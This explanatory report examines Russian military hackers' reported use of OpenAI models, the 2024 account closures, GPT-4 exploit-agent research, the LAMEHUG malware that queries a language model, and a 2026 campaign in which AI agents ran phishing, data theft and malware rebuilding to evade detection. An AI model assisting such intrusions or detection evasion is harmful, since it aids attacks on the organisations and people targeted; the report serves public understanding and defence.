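# Forest Blizzard's use of OpenAI models and the account closures of February 2024

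## What Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed on 14 February 2024

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that hackers from Russian military intelligence had used OpenAI's large language models. These programs, trained on large amounts of text, answer questions and write prose or code. The hackers had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging and had sought help with simple scripts. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified, along with those of four other state-linked groups, and wrote that its models offered such users only limited help.

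### The group

Forest Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers it links to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The UK government's *Profile GRU cyber and hybrid threat operations* lists the unit, formally the 85th Main Special Service Centre, as one of three GRU units with known cyber capabilities. The group has been active since at least 2004, according to *APT28* (2017), its entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods.

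That entry gives more than a dozen names for the same group. According to Zettl-Schabath, Gschwend and Borrett (2023), in *APT28*, FireEye and Mandiant call it APT28, CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear, Kaspersky calls it Sofacy and Trend Micro calls it Pawn Storm. Microsoft called it Strontium until April 2023, when it renamed every group it tracked after the weather (Microsoft, 2023). The second word of each new name gives the country (Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea), and the first word distinguishes groups from the same country. Forest Blizzard is therefore separate from Midnight Blizzard. Pashankar (2024), in *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations*, noted that Midnight Blizzard, also suspected to be Russian, had broken into the email of Microsoft executives, a breach Microsoft made public in January 2024.

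Branding explains some of the proliferation of threat actor names. The better explanation, according to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025), is that each company names what it observes, and companies observe different things. Two names can therefore cover activity that overlaps but isn't identical. Microsoft writes only that Forest Blizzard "overlaps with" what others track as APT28 and Fancy Bear. In June 2025 it began publishing a joint table of equivalent names with CrowdStrike, but said in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that it did not plan to create a single standard.

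Outside the security industry, the group is known mostly for the 2016 US election. A federal indictment, which the National Security Archive's *US v Viktor Borisovich Netyksho, et al* (2018) dates to 13 July 2018, charged twelve GRU officers from Unit 26165 and a sister unit, 74455. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, prosecutors alleged that officers of Unit 26165 sent spearphishing emails (messages tailored to trick a particular person into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) to staff and volunteers of Hillary Clinton's campaign, including its chairman. The officers allegedly used the same method to enter the networks of the Democratic National Committee and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, where they watched the computers of dozens of employees and planted hundreds of malicious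 files. Prosecutors also alleged that the two units then arranged the release of the stolen documents through a website, DCLeaks, and an invented Romanian hacker, Guccifer 2.0. The department noted that defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty. A second US indictment in 2018, which MITRE ATT&CK summarises, named five officers of Unit 26165 over operations against anti-doping agencies, a US nuclear facility and the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

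Since 2022 much of the unit's work has concerned the war in Ukraine. In May 2025, twenty-one agencies from eleven countries described this work in *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, an advisory published by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The unit had targeted dozens of organisations, including companies moving aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail. Once inside a network, it looked for accounts with access to shipping manifests and train schedules, which showed the sender, recipient, route and cargo. It also tried to break into internet-connected cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations. In a sample covering more than 10,000 cameras, 81 per cent of the attempts were on cameras in Ukraine and most of the rest were on cameras in neighbouring countries. The agencies list Forest Blizzard among the unit's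 names, but warn that company labels may not exactly match the US government's own understanding.

### How the companies found the accounts

From what the two companies have described, the search started with the hackers' equipment, not with a suspicious chatbot conversation. Microsoft tracks more than 300 "threat actors", its term for people and groups that carry out hostile operations online, and 160 of them work for states. Each group leaves traces in the identities it adopts and in its infrastructure, the machines and addresses it uses to run attacks. Microsoft's analysts and automated systems continually compare these traces and, over time, attribute certain infrastructure to a certain group.

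The activity in the February report came, in Microsoft's words, "from known threat actor infrastructure". Microsoft saw signs there that the groups were using language models and passed what it had to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform and then terminated the groups' accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI describes its side of the work only in general terms, explaining that its investigators use its own models to pursue leads, study how adversaries interact with the platform and try to judge their wider intentions.

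Neither company has said publicly what connected the OpenAI accounts to Forest Blizzard's infrastructure, whether an internet address, an email address or something else. Nor has either made clear whether the descriptions of the queries come from what Microsoft saw or from OpenAI's records of the conversations.

The attribution consists of two claims, which are not equally well supported. One is that the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard belongs to Unit 26165. Others agree with Microsoft on this, including American prosecutors and the agencies behind the 2025 advisory. Under Microsoft's naming system, a group carries a provisional "Storm" number until analysts have high confidence about who is behind it, and Microsoft aims to know the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives before giving it a full name. Forest Blizzard had long since passed the provisional stage.

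The other claim is that the people using these OpenAI accounts were Forest Blizzard. This rests on Microsoft's tracking, and outsiders cannot check it because neither company published the technical identifiers that tied the accounts to the group. OpenAI's report uses Microsoft's names for the groups, credits Microsoft's information and refers readers to Microsoft for technical detail, so it does not provide clear independent confirmation. OpenAI may well have tested the match against its own data, but it does not say. Security companies are wary of adopting others' conclusions in this way. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* states that the firm would not accept another organisation's attribution without verifying it independently. Its chief executive followed that rule before a US Senate committee in February 2021, when he discussed the breach of the software company SolarWinds using the name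 of a cluster of activity and did not name Russia.

The attribution is credible because Microsoft has followed the group for years and a false match would have embarrassed it. But the evidence is one company's judgement. A search that starts from known infrastructure finds officers who opened ChatGPT from a machine Microsoft was already watching, but it would probably miss a colleague who used a laptop and email address with no known link to the group. The accounts in the report are therefore best read as a minimum.

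### Two reports, one event

Microsoft and OpenAI published their reports on the same day and had plainly coordinated. Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI, as Pashankar reported. Both reports cover Forest Blizzard and the same four other groups: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran and Emerald Sleet from North Korea.

OpenAI's document is shorter and has only one sentence on Forest Blizzard. Microsoft's has a profile of the group, a short description of what it asked about, and two labels, "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques", for classifying that activity in the catalogues that defenders share. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), a glossier companion released the same day, has at least a line on how each of the other four groups used language models,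 but its paragraph on Forest Blizzard covers only who they are and whom they attack. Almost everything public about the Russian group's queries therefore comes from one sentence by OpenAI and a few lines by Microsoft.

The two companies describe the closures slightly differently. OpenAI writes that it terminated "the identified OpenAI accounts" associated with the five groups. Microsoft writes that "all accounts and assets" associated with Forest Blizzard have been disabled, and uses the same wording for each of the other groups. "All" can hardly mean more than "identified" here, because nobody can disable an account without having found it. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in its report that it will not be able to stop every instance of misuse. Microsoft does not define "assets", which might refer to something on its own services, or to servers and domains.

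Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported Microsoft as saying that all the cases it had detected involved models belonging to Microsoft or OpenAI. The two companies could not see whether Forest Blizzard was also using another company's model, or one it had downloaded and ran itself. Microsoft also said that the five groups were a sample of the activity it had observed, chosen because they best illustrated techniques the industry should track, so it may have left out other groups.

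Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Reuters that the disclosure was one of the first cases, if not the first, of an AI company publicly discussing how hackers used its technology. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described the company as the first AI research lab to publish reports on its disruptions.

### The principles and the ban

Alongside its findings Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hackers, organised manipulators of opinion and criminal syndicates who use AI:

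- **Action against identified users.** When Microsoft detects that a group it tracks is using its AI services, it will disrupt that use, for instance by disabling accounts, ending services or limiting access.
- **Notice to other providers.** When it sees such a group using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can verify the finding and act under its own policies.
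- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with others about what it detects.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public about the "nature and extent" of the use it finds on its systems and about its response, "as appropriate".

The second principle nearly describes what had just happened with OpenAI. In its own report, OpenAI commits in similar terms to monitoring, sharing information, learning from misuse and informing the public.

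Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, explained the first principle in a Reuters interview carried by Insurance Journal. He said the ban applied whether or not a group had broken any law or terms of service. He said of the hackers Microsoft tracks, "we don't want them to have access to this technology". Because the ban depends on who the user is, an officer of Unit 26165 would lose an account even for harmless requests, so the closures do not show that Forest Blizzard asked for anything forbidden.

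The ban did not cover Microsoft products such as its search engine, Bing, so the policy still allowed the same officers to look up satellite protocols there. Burt defended the difference by saying that AI was "both new and incredibly powerful". That is a reason for caution about what the technology might become, but it is a little hard to square with his remark in the same interview that the hackers were using it "like any other user".

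### What the companies withheld

When Reuters asked about scale, neither Burt nor Rotsted would give the volume of activity or the number of accounts suspended, according to Insurance Journal. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether one officer was experimenting or the practice had spread through the unit. Microsoft had promised that same day to report the extent of such use "as appropriate", and the refusal shows how much discretion that phrase leaves.

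Neither company says when Forest Blizzard used the models or when the accounts opened or closed, although Microsoft says Salmon Typhoon used them "throughout 2023". Without dates, the queries cannot be matched to particular operations in Ukraine. The companies also published none of the group's prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft says the model declined to help Salmon Typhoon with potentially malicious code, but does not say whether it refused any of Forest Blizzard's requests.

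OpenAI also did not identify the model. It mentions GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, only in connection with earlier safety tests, and says only that the hackers used "our services". That phrase could mean ChatGPT, where a person types in questions, or the programming interface, through which a customer's software can send requests automatically and in bulk. Use of the programming interface would suggest a more deliberate effort. In *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors*, a later episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, a Microsoft researcher went through the Forest Blizzard findings again but gave none of the missing details.

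## What the reported queries show

OpenAI writes that Forest Blizzard used its services "primarily" for open-source research (research using publicly available material) into satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and for help with scripts. Microsoft lists the same subjects and adds "specific technical parameters", without naming any. It also mentions "generic research" in support of the group's hacking but gives no details.

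A company can see in its records that a user asked about radar imaging, but Microsoft was interpreting the questions when it said they "may pertain to conventional military operations in Ukraine" and suggest an attempt to gain in-depth knowledge of satellite capabilities.

Microsoft classifies the satellite and radar questions as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", which it defines as using language models to gather "actionable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities". This label can cover activity that is less hostile than it sounds. Microsoft also applies it to questions from Salmon Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups, that it compares to ordinary use of a search engine. The label "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques" is just as broad, since its definition covers both basic scripting tasks and scripts that could be used in a cyberattack.

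Microsoft applied only two labels to Forest Blizzard's activity. It applied three or four to each of the other four groups, including labels for composing deceptive messages, studying known software flaws and evading detection. Unless the "generic research" included something worse, the Russian group's reported questions were the furthest from hacking of the five.

### Satellite links and radar images

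A satellite communication protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between a terminal on the ground (a dish and a modem), a satellite and the operator's ground station. The rules specify how the signal encodes ones and zeros, how terminals share a channel and how a receiver corrects errors. Many protocols are public. Anyone can download DVB-S2, a standard used for much satellite television and broadband, because manufacturers need it to build compatible equipment. The same knowledge is needed to connect a remote village and to jam or intercept an enemy's link.

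Neither company specifies what kind of radar imaging the group asked about. Imaging radar on satellites is usually synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. It supplies its own illumination, so it works in darkness, and the microwaves pass through cloud.

A simple satellite radar can't produce a sharp image because its beam spreads by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a 5-metre antenna, a beam from 700 kilometres away covers about 4 kilometres of ground along the satellite's path (0.03 ÷ 5 × 700 km = 4.2 km). The radar could not separate two objects side by side within that stretch. It would need an antenna kilometres long to do so.

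Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion instead. An object stays in the beam while the satellite flies those 4 kilometres, and the radar records each echo's strength and phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). The distance to the object changes slightly from pulse to pulse, so the phase shifts in a pattern that depends on where the object lies along the track. A computer uses these patterns to combine the echoes as though a single antenna 4 kilometres long had received them. The resolution along the track is then about half the length of the real antenna, or 2.5 metres in this example, whatever the distance. Operators can sharpen it further by keeping the beam on one place for longer.

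Three parameters would interest almost any army:

- **Resolution** is the smallest gap at which two objects still appear separate. At 10 metres a tank is a bright dot at best, while at half a metre its outline begins to show.
- **Revisit time** is the wait between one chance to image a place and the next. Troops who know it can move between passes, and a commander who uses the images knows how stale they may be.
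- **Frequency band** affects what a radar can see, since longer waves get through foliage better. For a communications link, the band also tells a jammer where to transmit.

Commercial satellite operators advertise many of these parameters to customers. An army might need the same parameter to hide from a satellite or to use one, so even a list of the parameters might not have shown which purpose the officers had in mind.

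### The scripts

Microsoft names four scripting tasks, all of them routine in fields such as accounting and biology. For example, a weather service might have 50,000 text files of old station readings and want every frosty day at one station. Its script would open the files and sort them into folders by year (file manipulation). It would find the dates with a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits", and keep only the rows for the right station with temperatures below zero (data selection). To finish sooner, it would divide the files among the computer's processor cores (multiprocessing).

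Hackers who steal large numbers of files also need a way to search them. According to a May 2025 advisory from CISA and its partners, Unit 26165 collected email from logistics companies over long periods and sought, among other things, the registration numbers of containers carrying aid to Ukraine. Those numbers have a standard format of four letters and seven digits, so a regular expression could find them in a million emails within minutes. There is no public evidence that Forest Blizzard asked a model for a script to do this. Microsoft wrote only that the help might "potentially automate or optimize technical operations", which could also describe legitimate work.

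### What the satellite questions may have been for

Forest Blizzard may have asked about satellites and radar to support Russia's conventional forces in Ukraine or to prepare attacks on satellite networks. It may also have been doing little more than trying out a new tool.

The unit's record makes the battlefield explanation plausible. The unit used its campaign against aid shipments, and most likely the border cameras, to track supplies moving into Ukraine. From March 2022, according to CISA, servers controlled by the unit sent requests to the cameras, trying publicly documented default passwords and guesses. A camera that accepted the request returned a snapshot of what it was filming. The UK government's July 2025 profile of the GRU describes work closer to the fighting. It cites industry reporting that the unit used malware to locate Ukrainian howitzers between 2014 and 2016, and states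 that the unit conducted reconnaissance on the shelter in Mariupol's theatre on 15 March 2022, the day before Russian forces struck it.

Officers with those duties could have good reason to learn what radar satellites can detect. But neither government document connects the camera or logistics campaign with satellite imagery or a language model. Russia's armed forces also have satellite specialists, who are unlikely to need ChatGPT to explain radar. Perhaps the hackers wanted enough background to understand documents they had stolen or to choose their next target. This is a guess, but it would fit questions about how a technology works.

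The idea that the group was preparing to attack a satellite network is persuasive in large part because of an earlier attack. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network belonging to the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* describes how modems in Ukraine flooded the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for others to stay online. The intruders had also entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that gives remote users access to a private network. From there they reached the part of the system that manages customers' modems and sent legitimate commands to a large number of them at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe dropped off the network. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised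 the satellite itself.

The official sources reviewed here blame Russia for the Viasat attack, but none blames Unit 26165. CISA's *U.S. Government Attributes Cyberattacks on SATCOM Networks to Russian State-Sponsored Malicious Cyber* (2022) says the attack aimed to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and attributes it to Russia. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) does the same, although it blames Russian military intelligence for separate attacks that January. The UK government's 2025 profile sorts years of incidents by GRU unit and mentions Viasat, but lists it under none of the three units.

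The limited evidence on which unit carried out the Viasat attack points to Sandworm, the hackers of Unit 74455, rather than Forest Blizzard. MITRE's *AcidRain* (2024) reports that Ukrainian government sources linked Sandworm to AcidRain, the data-destroying malware associated with the attack. The security firm IOActive (2022) also thought Unit 74455 was probably responsible, acting alone or with another part of the GRU. Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28, is mentioned in connection with the attack because AcidRain resembles an older program, VPNFilter. According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, the FBI first attributed VPNFilter to APT28, but the US National Security Agency later attributed it to Sandworm.

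In 2022, CISA researchers found hackers inside an American satellite communications provider and blamed Fancy Bear, another name for Forest Blizzard, according to CyberScoop's *CISA researchers*. The hackers had apparently been there for months. They seem to have exploited a 2018 flaw in a VPN that the company had not patched, and they stole VPN users' login details. The company used the same login details for its emergency accounts, which made it easier for the hackers to move around. CISA found them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the group's interest in satellite companies did not begin with the chatbot.

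Yet in both cases the attackers got in through a VPN, as they might have at a bank. General knowledge of satellite protocols would not have helped them do that. It might have helped them understand the traffic once inside, but the KA-SAT attack required more specific knowledge. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reported that a Viasat executive told a security conference the attackers had detailed knowledge of the system they compromised. Radar imaging is even harder to fit into this explanation, because it has little to do with breaking into a broadband network. Support for conventional operations accounts for both subjects, since an army may want to intercept satellite links as well as hide from radar.

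Microsoft leans towards seeing the activity as experimentation, calling it representative of an adversary "exploring the use cases of a new technology". The range of questions, from radar to regular expressions, is what one would expect from people finding out what a chatbot is good for. ChatGPT had been public for less than fifteen months when the companies disclosed the activity. But people usually try a new tool on something from their own work, so the queries could easily have been experimental and still have had a military purpose. Most likely, officers were trying out the model on subjects connected with their duties. Those duties probably had more to do with the war than with sabotaging a satellite network, though the evidence for this is thin.

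### A comparison from 2025

State hackers outside Russia, including in countries not at war, have also asked about satellites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Several users had looked for public information on satellite communications technologies as part of research into the US military and government. They also asked about US Special Operations Command, the locations of particular ground station terminals, and the equipment behind two classified US networks, including which companies supported it.

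These questions reveal more than Forest Blizzard's do. Someone may ask how a protocol works only to understand it, but a person who asks where a terminal is and who maintains it may be choosing a target. Users of the same group of accounts also asked for a script to try many username and password combinations against file servers, which is much harder to explain as office work than file manipulation is. Some of the difference may come from the reporting, since OpenAI gave the Chinese accounts more than two pages in 2025 and Forest Blizzard one sentence in 2024. The Russian questions might look more pointed if the company had described them as fully.

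### The limits of this evidence

Even a full transcript would leave the purpose uncertain. A user can ask about satellite revisit times to hide a convoy, plan a purchase of images or satisfy curiosity, without telling the model why. Microsoft's "may pertain" assessment rests on who the users were and what their unit does, and outsiders can draw the same inference with the same confidence.

No one outside the companies knows whether the answers were right. Language models of that period often stated false technical details fluently, and a wrong frequency or resolution could have misled an officer who didn't check it. OpenAI could in principle compare its model's answers with published specifications, but it has not reported doing so for these accounts.

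OpenAI can see little of what users do with a model's answers after a conversation. An officer could use a script in a live operation or never run it, and the conversation would look the same. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in a June 2025 report on suspected North Korean job fraud, writing that it could not independently assess whether the operations had succeeded because that would require information from others. No public source has matched a Forest Blizzard query to a later intrusion or strike.

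The group may also have used AI beyond the known accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that hackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The people behind the Chinese accounts, for example, used OpenAI's models for tasks that included setting up DeepSeek, a Chinese model that people can download and run on their own machines.

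## How much the models helped, and what the group did with AI later

When it announced the closures, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond those already available from public tools that don't use AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that the two companies had found no "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely" and no particularly novel techniques.

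In these statements, neither company wrote that Forest Blizzard gained little. OpenAI was describing GPT-4's abilities as experts had judged them in earlier tests, and Microsoft was describing what it had seen hackers do. The officers' gains also depend on what they already knew and how they used the answers, and neither company claimed to have measured those things.

The summary line of OpenAI's post says "our findings show", as if the investigation of the accounts had established the models' limits. The body of the post more carefully calls the activity "consistent with" the earlier tests. Simple requests are weak evidence of what a model can't do, because an officer who asks for a regular expression will get one whether or not the model could also write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

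Microsoft doesn't define "significant" in its statement, which covers only the models the company monitored. Victims also can't easily tell when an attacker has used a model, because a phishing email drafted with ChatGPT looks like any other.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI based its claim on "previous red team assessments", in which experts test what harmful help they can get from a model. These are probably the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published when the model was released in March 2023. Those tests also involved outside cybersecurity experts and led to much the same conclusion.

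Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields ranging from chemistry to law to test early versions of GPT-4, including one with minimal safeguards. The cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough to process at once, but that it did poorly at building exploits. It also did poorly at listing targets for a phishing campaign, but wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 didn't improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network, and was worse than those tools at finding new flaws. It might speed up some other work, such as summarising stolen data.

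This testing was qualitative, so "limited" is the judgement of a group of experts rather than a measurement. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cybersecurity testers, the number of tasks or any success rates, and it acknowledges that the exercise was not comprehensive. The judgement was also at least eleven months old by February 2024.

A bigger problem is that the cybersecurity tests did not cover most of what Forest Blizzard reportedly did. Reading up on radar imaging, for example, is not a "malicious cybersecurity task". In the closest test in the system card, testers researched questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, but warned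 that answers were often vague or wrong, especially long ones.

A hacker who knows networks but not radar is similar to those untrained users, so the models may well have saved Forest Blizzard some hours of reading on the subjects it asked about. This is an inference from a different field, and a few hours matter little to an intelligence service, but the comparison is more relevant than a test of exploit writing.

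### GPT-4 with tools

Experiments in early 2024 showed that GPT-4 could do considerably more when researchers gave it tools. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched. They wrote an agent, a program that lets a model take actions, in 91 lines of code. It could browse websites, search the web, run commands and edit files, then read the results and choose its next step.

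The researchers reproduced 15 flaws, nearly all of them from real open-source software, in an isolated environment and tested the agent on them. When given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. It succeeded in 40 per cent of all attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7 per cent). It identified the right weakness in a third of cases but could rarely exploit it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), released in the same month as the disclosure, reported better results on an easier task. Without advance knowledge of the flaws, a GPT-4 agent exploited 11 of 15 on test websites within five attempts.

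Fang and colleagues also estimated that an attempt cost $3.52 on average, or about $8.80 per working exploit at a 40 per cent success rate (3.52 ÷ 0.4). They estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

The sample was small and included only flaws that the researchers could reproduce. Because the agent could search the web, some of its success may have come from exploits that other people had published. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits. The researchers used a later version of the model, which explains part of the difference, but the tools probably explain more of it, since an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. The system card doesn't describe a setup like this in its cybersecurity tests.

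OpenAI's assessment was thus reasonable for GPT-4 as a chat assistant but understated what a programmer could build around it. No public evidence shows that Forest Blizzard had built anything like this, and it might not have gained much if it had. Uplift (how much more a user can do with a model than without it) depends on the user, and a cheap way to attack known flaws is worth more to an amateur than to such an experienced unit.

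### The British forecasts

Three weeks before the disclosure, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers mainly with reconnaissance and deceiving people, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

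The NCSC's assessment was less reassuring than OpenAI's statement, but the two are compatible. OpenAI described one model as it was then, while the NCSC considered every kind of attacker over the next two years. Slightly reducing the effort needed for each phishing email can lead to many more attacks, even if no single attack is new.

In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast to 2027. It expected AI to keep making parts of an intrusion faster and more effective, and to further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. It thought advanced attacks were unlikely to be automated from start to finish before 2027, so skilled people would still have to take part.

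### LAMEHUG

Two months later, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that queried a language model during the attack. It called the program LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA discovers LAMEHUG malware* (2025), the agency had received reports on 10 July of suspicious emails to Ukrainian government bodies. The hackers sent them from compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, one version of which was disguised as an AI image generator.

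LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It reached the model through Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models and lets other programs send them requests. The malware contained fixed, plain-language descriptions of what the hackers wanted done. The model turned these into commands, which LAMEHUG ran on the victim's computer. According to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), the program collected documents from specific folders and information about the system, then sent them to servers the hackers controlled.

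CERT-UA linked the activity to Forest Blizzard with "a moderate level of confidence", in the translation quoted by Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE leaves out that qualification. Google also attributed the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, to the group. In November 2025, Google said PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware it had seen query a language model in live operations.

It isn't obvious what the hackers gained from using a model, since they could have written the commands themselves and malware has collected documents for decades without AI. The model may have helped hide the malware, because security software often recognises malware by the commands inside it, and LAMEHUG's commands did not exist until the model produced them. But the malware had to contact Hugging Face, which might stand out on a ministry's network, and a faulty answer from the model could make the theft fail. In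 *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, Microsoft called malware of this type "experimental and uneven" and cited problems with reliability and delay.

LAMEHUG therefore looks like another experiment, though a more serious one than the queries of 2024, because the hackers made a model a working part of their malware and sent that malware to real targets.

### What closing an account can do

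OpenAI could cut off Forest Blizzard in 2024 because its models ran on computers the company controlled. Qwen2.5-Coder is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and its developer, Alibaba, cannot recall the copies. A compressed version fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The model's 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, but about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each.

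The malware used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face. That service requires an access token, a code that identifies the account making a request, and Google thought the hackers had probably stolen theirs. Hugging Face could disable any malware that relied on a particular token by cancelling it, but the hackers could then get another token or move the model to their own server.

Stolen API keys, which let software use a customer's AI account, also make account closures less effective at companies that don't release their models for download. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes criminals who stole such keys and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, so even a search that starts from known hacking infrastructure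 could miss them.

Account closures have nevertheless become routine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. Each closure delays the user, and the investigation behind it can help the company recognise the next case. But the company can also no longer see what that user is doing. If Forest Blizzard moved from ChatGPT to a model on its own server, OpenAI lost its only direct source of information about the group's use of AI.

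### The group's campaigns in 2026

Accounts of Forest Blizzard's campaigns in 2026 mostly describe familiar methods. In one campaign, according to the security company Trellix, the group exploited a Microsoft Office flaw within 24 hours of its public disclosure and sent malicious documents to targets in nine Eastern European countries. The NCSC had warned about this kind of speed, but the speed alone does not show that AI was involved, because a skilled team can also work that fast without AI.

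In a campaign against home and small-office routers, the hackers used an older technique. They redirected address lookups, which connect a website's name to the right server, to servers of their own. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) reported that the campaign affected more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices. The group then intercepted some targets' connections to Outlook's web service. A researcher told Krebs on Security (2026) that the hackers used no malware and worked in an "old-school, graybeard way".

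The group also used Hookedge, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) made of simple Windows scripts. Recorded Future's *BlueDelta Targets Defense and Diplomacy with HOOKEDGE* traces its use against organisations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye from September 2025. The hackers hid it in Word documents and controlled it through a free public web service. Recorded Future found that they were refining old methods rather than introducing new capabilities. For example, they lengthened the interval at which Hookedge checked for instructions from 30 to 61 minutes, probably because automated analysis systems often stop monitoring a program after an hour. The report does not mention AI. A chatbot could write scripts like these, but the group had built a similar backdoor, Headlace, by 2023.

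*Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group used Hookedge between July and September 2026 against a naval shipbuilder, a maker of military aircraft engines and a law enforcement agency in two NATO countries. Neither that article nor *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency* (Starks, 2026) mentions AI. An analyst at Symantec, the security company that found the intrusions, told Starks that a human operator had been choosing what to do next, rather than malware running a fixed routine. An AI agent also chooses its next step, so the analyst's observation doesn't entirely rule out the use of one.

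Investigators usually see only what hackers leave on a victim's computer, so they can miss AI use on the hackers' own computers. Microsoft lists emojis and conversational comments among the signs of AI-written code, and found them in malware from a North Korean group, but a careful hacker can delete both. Forest Blizzard may be using AI more than these accounts suggest, but its successes in 2026 did not visibly depend on it.

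### Why the 2024 assessment no longer holds

OpenAI's view had changed little by October 2025, when it reported that hackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Microsoft took a similar view in March 2026. It found that most malicious users relied on AI to produce text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided when to attack. It had seen early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use.

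By then Anthropic had seen a more advanced operation, which it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Each company sees mainly its own services and the victims it investigates, so Microsoft could be right about most hackers and still miss what the most ambitious were doing elsewhere.

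In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Russia-linked hackers had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, the company's attribution was consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a separate group from Forest Blizzard that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

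The hackers used AI at every stage. Agents registered web domains and set up servers for phishing, then sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operators directed the campaign and stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for these workflows.

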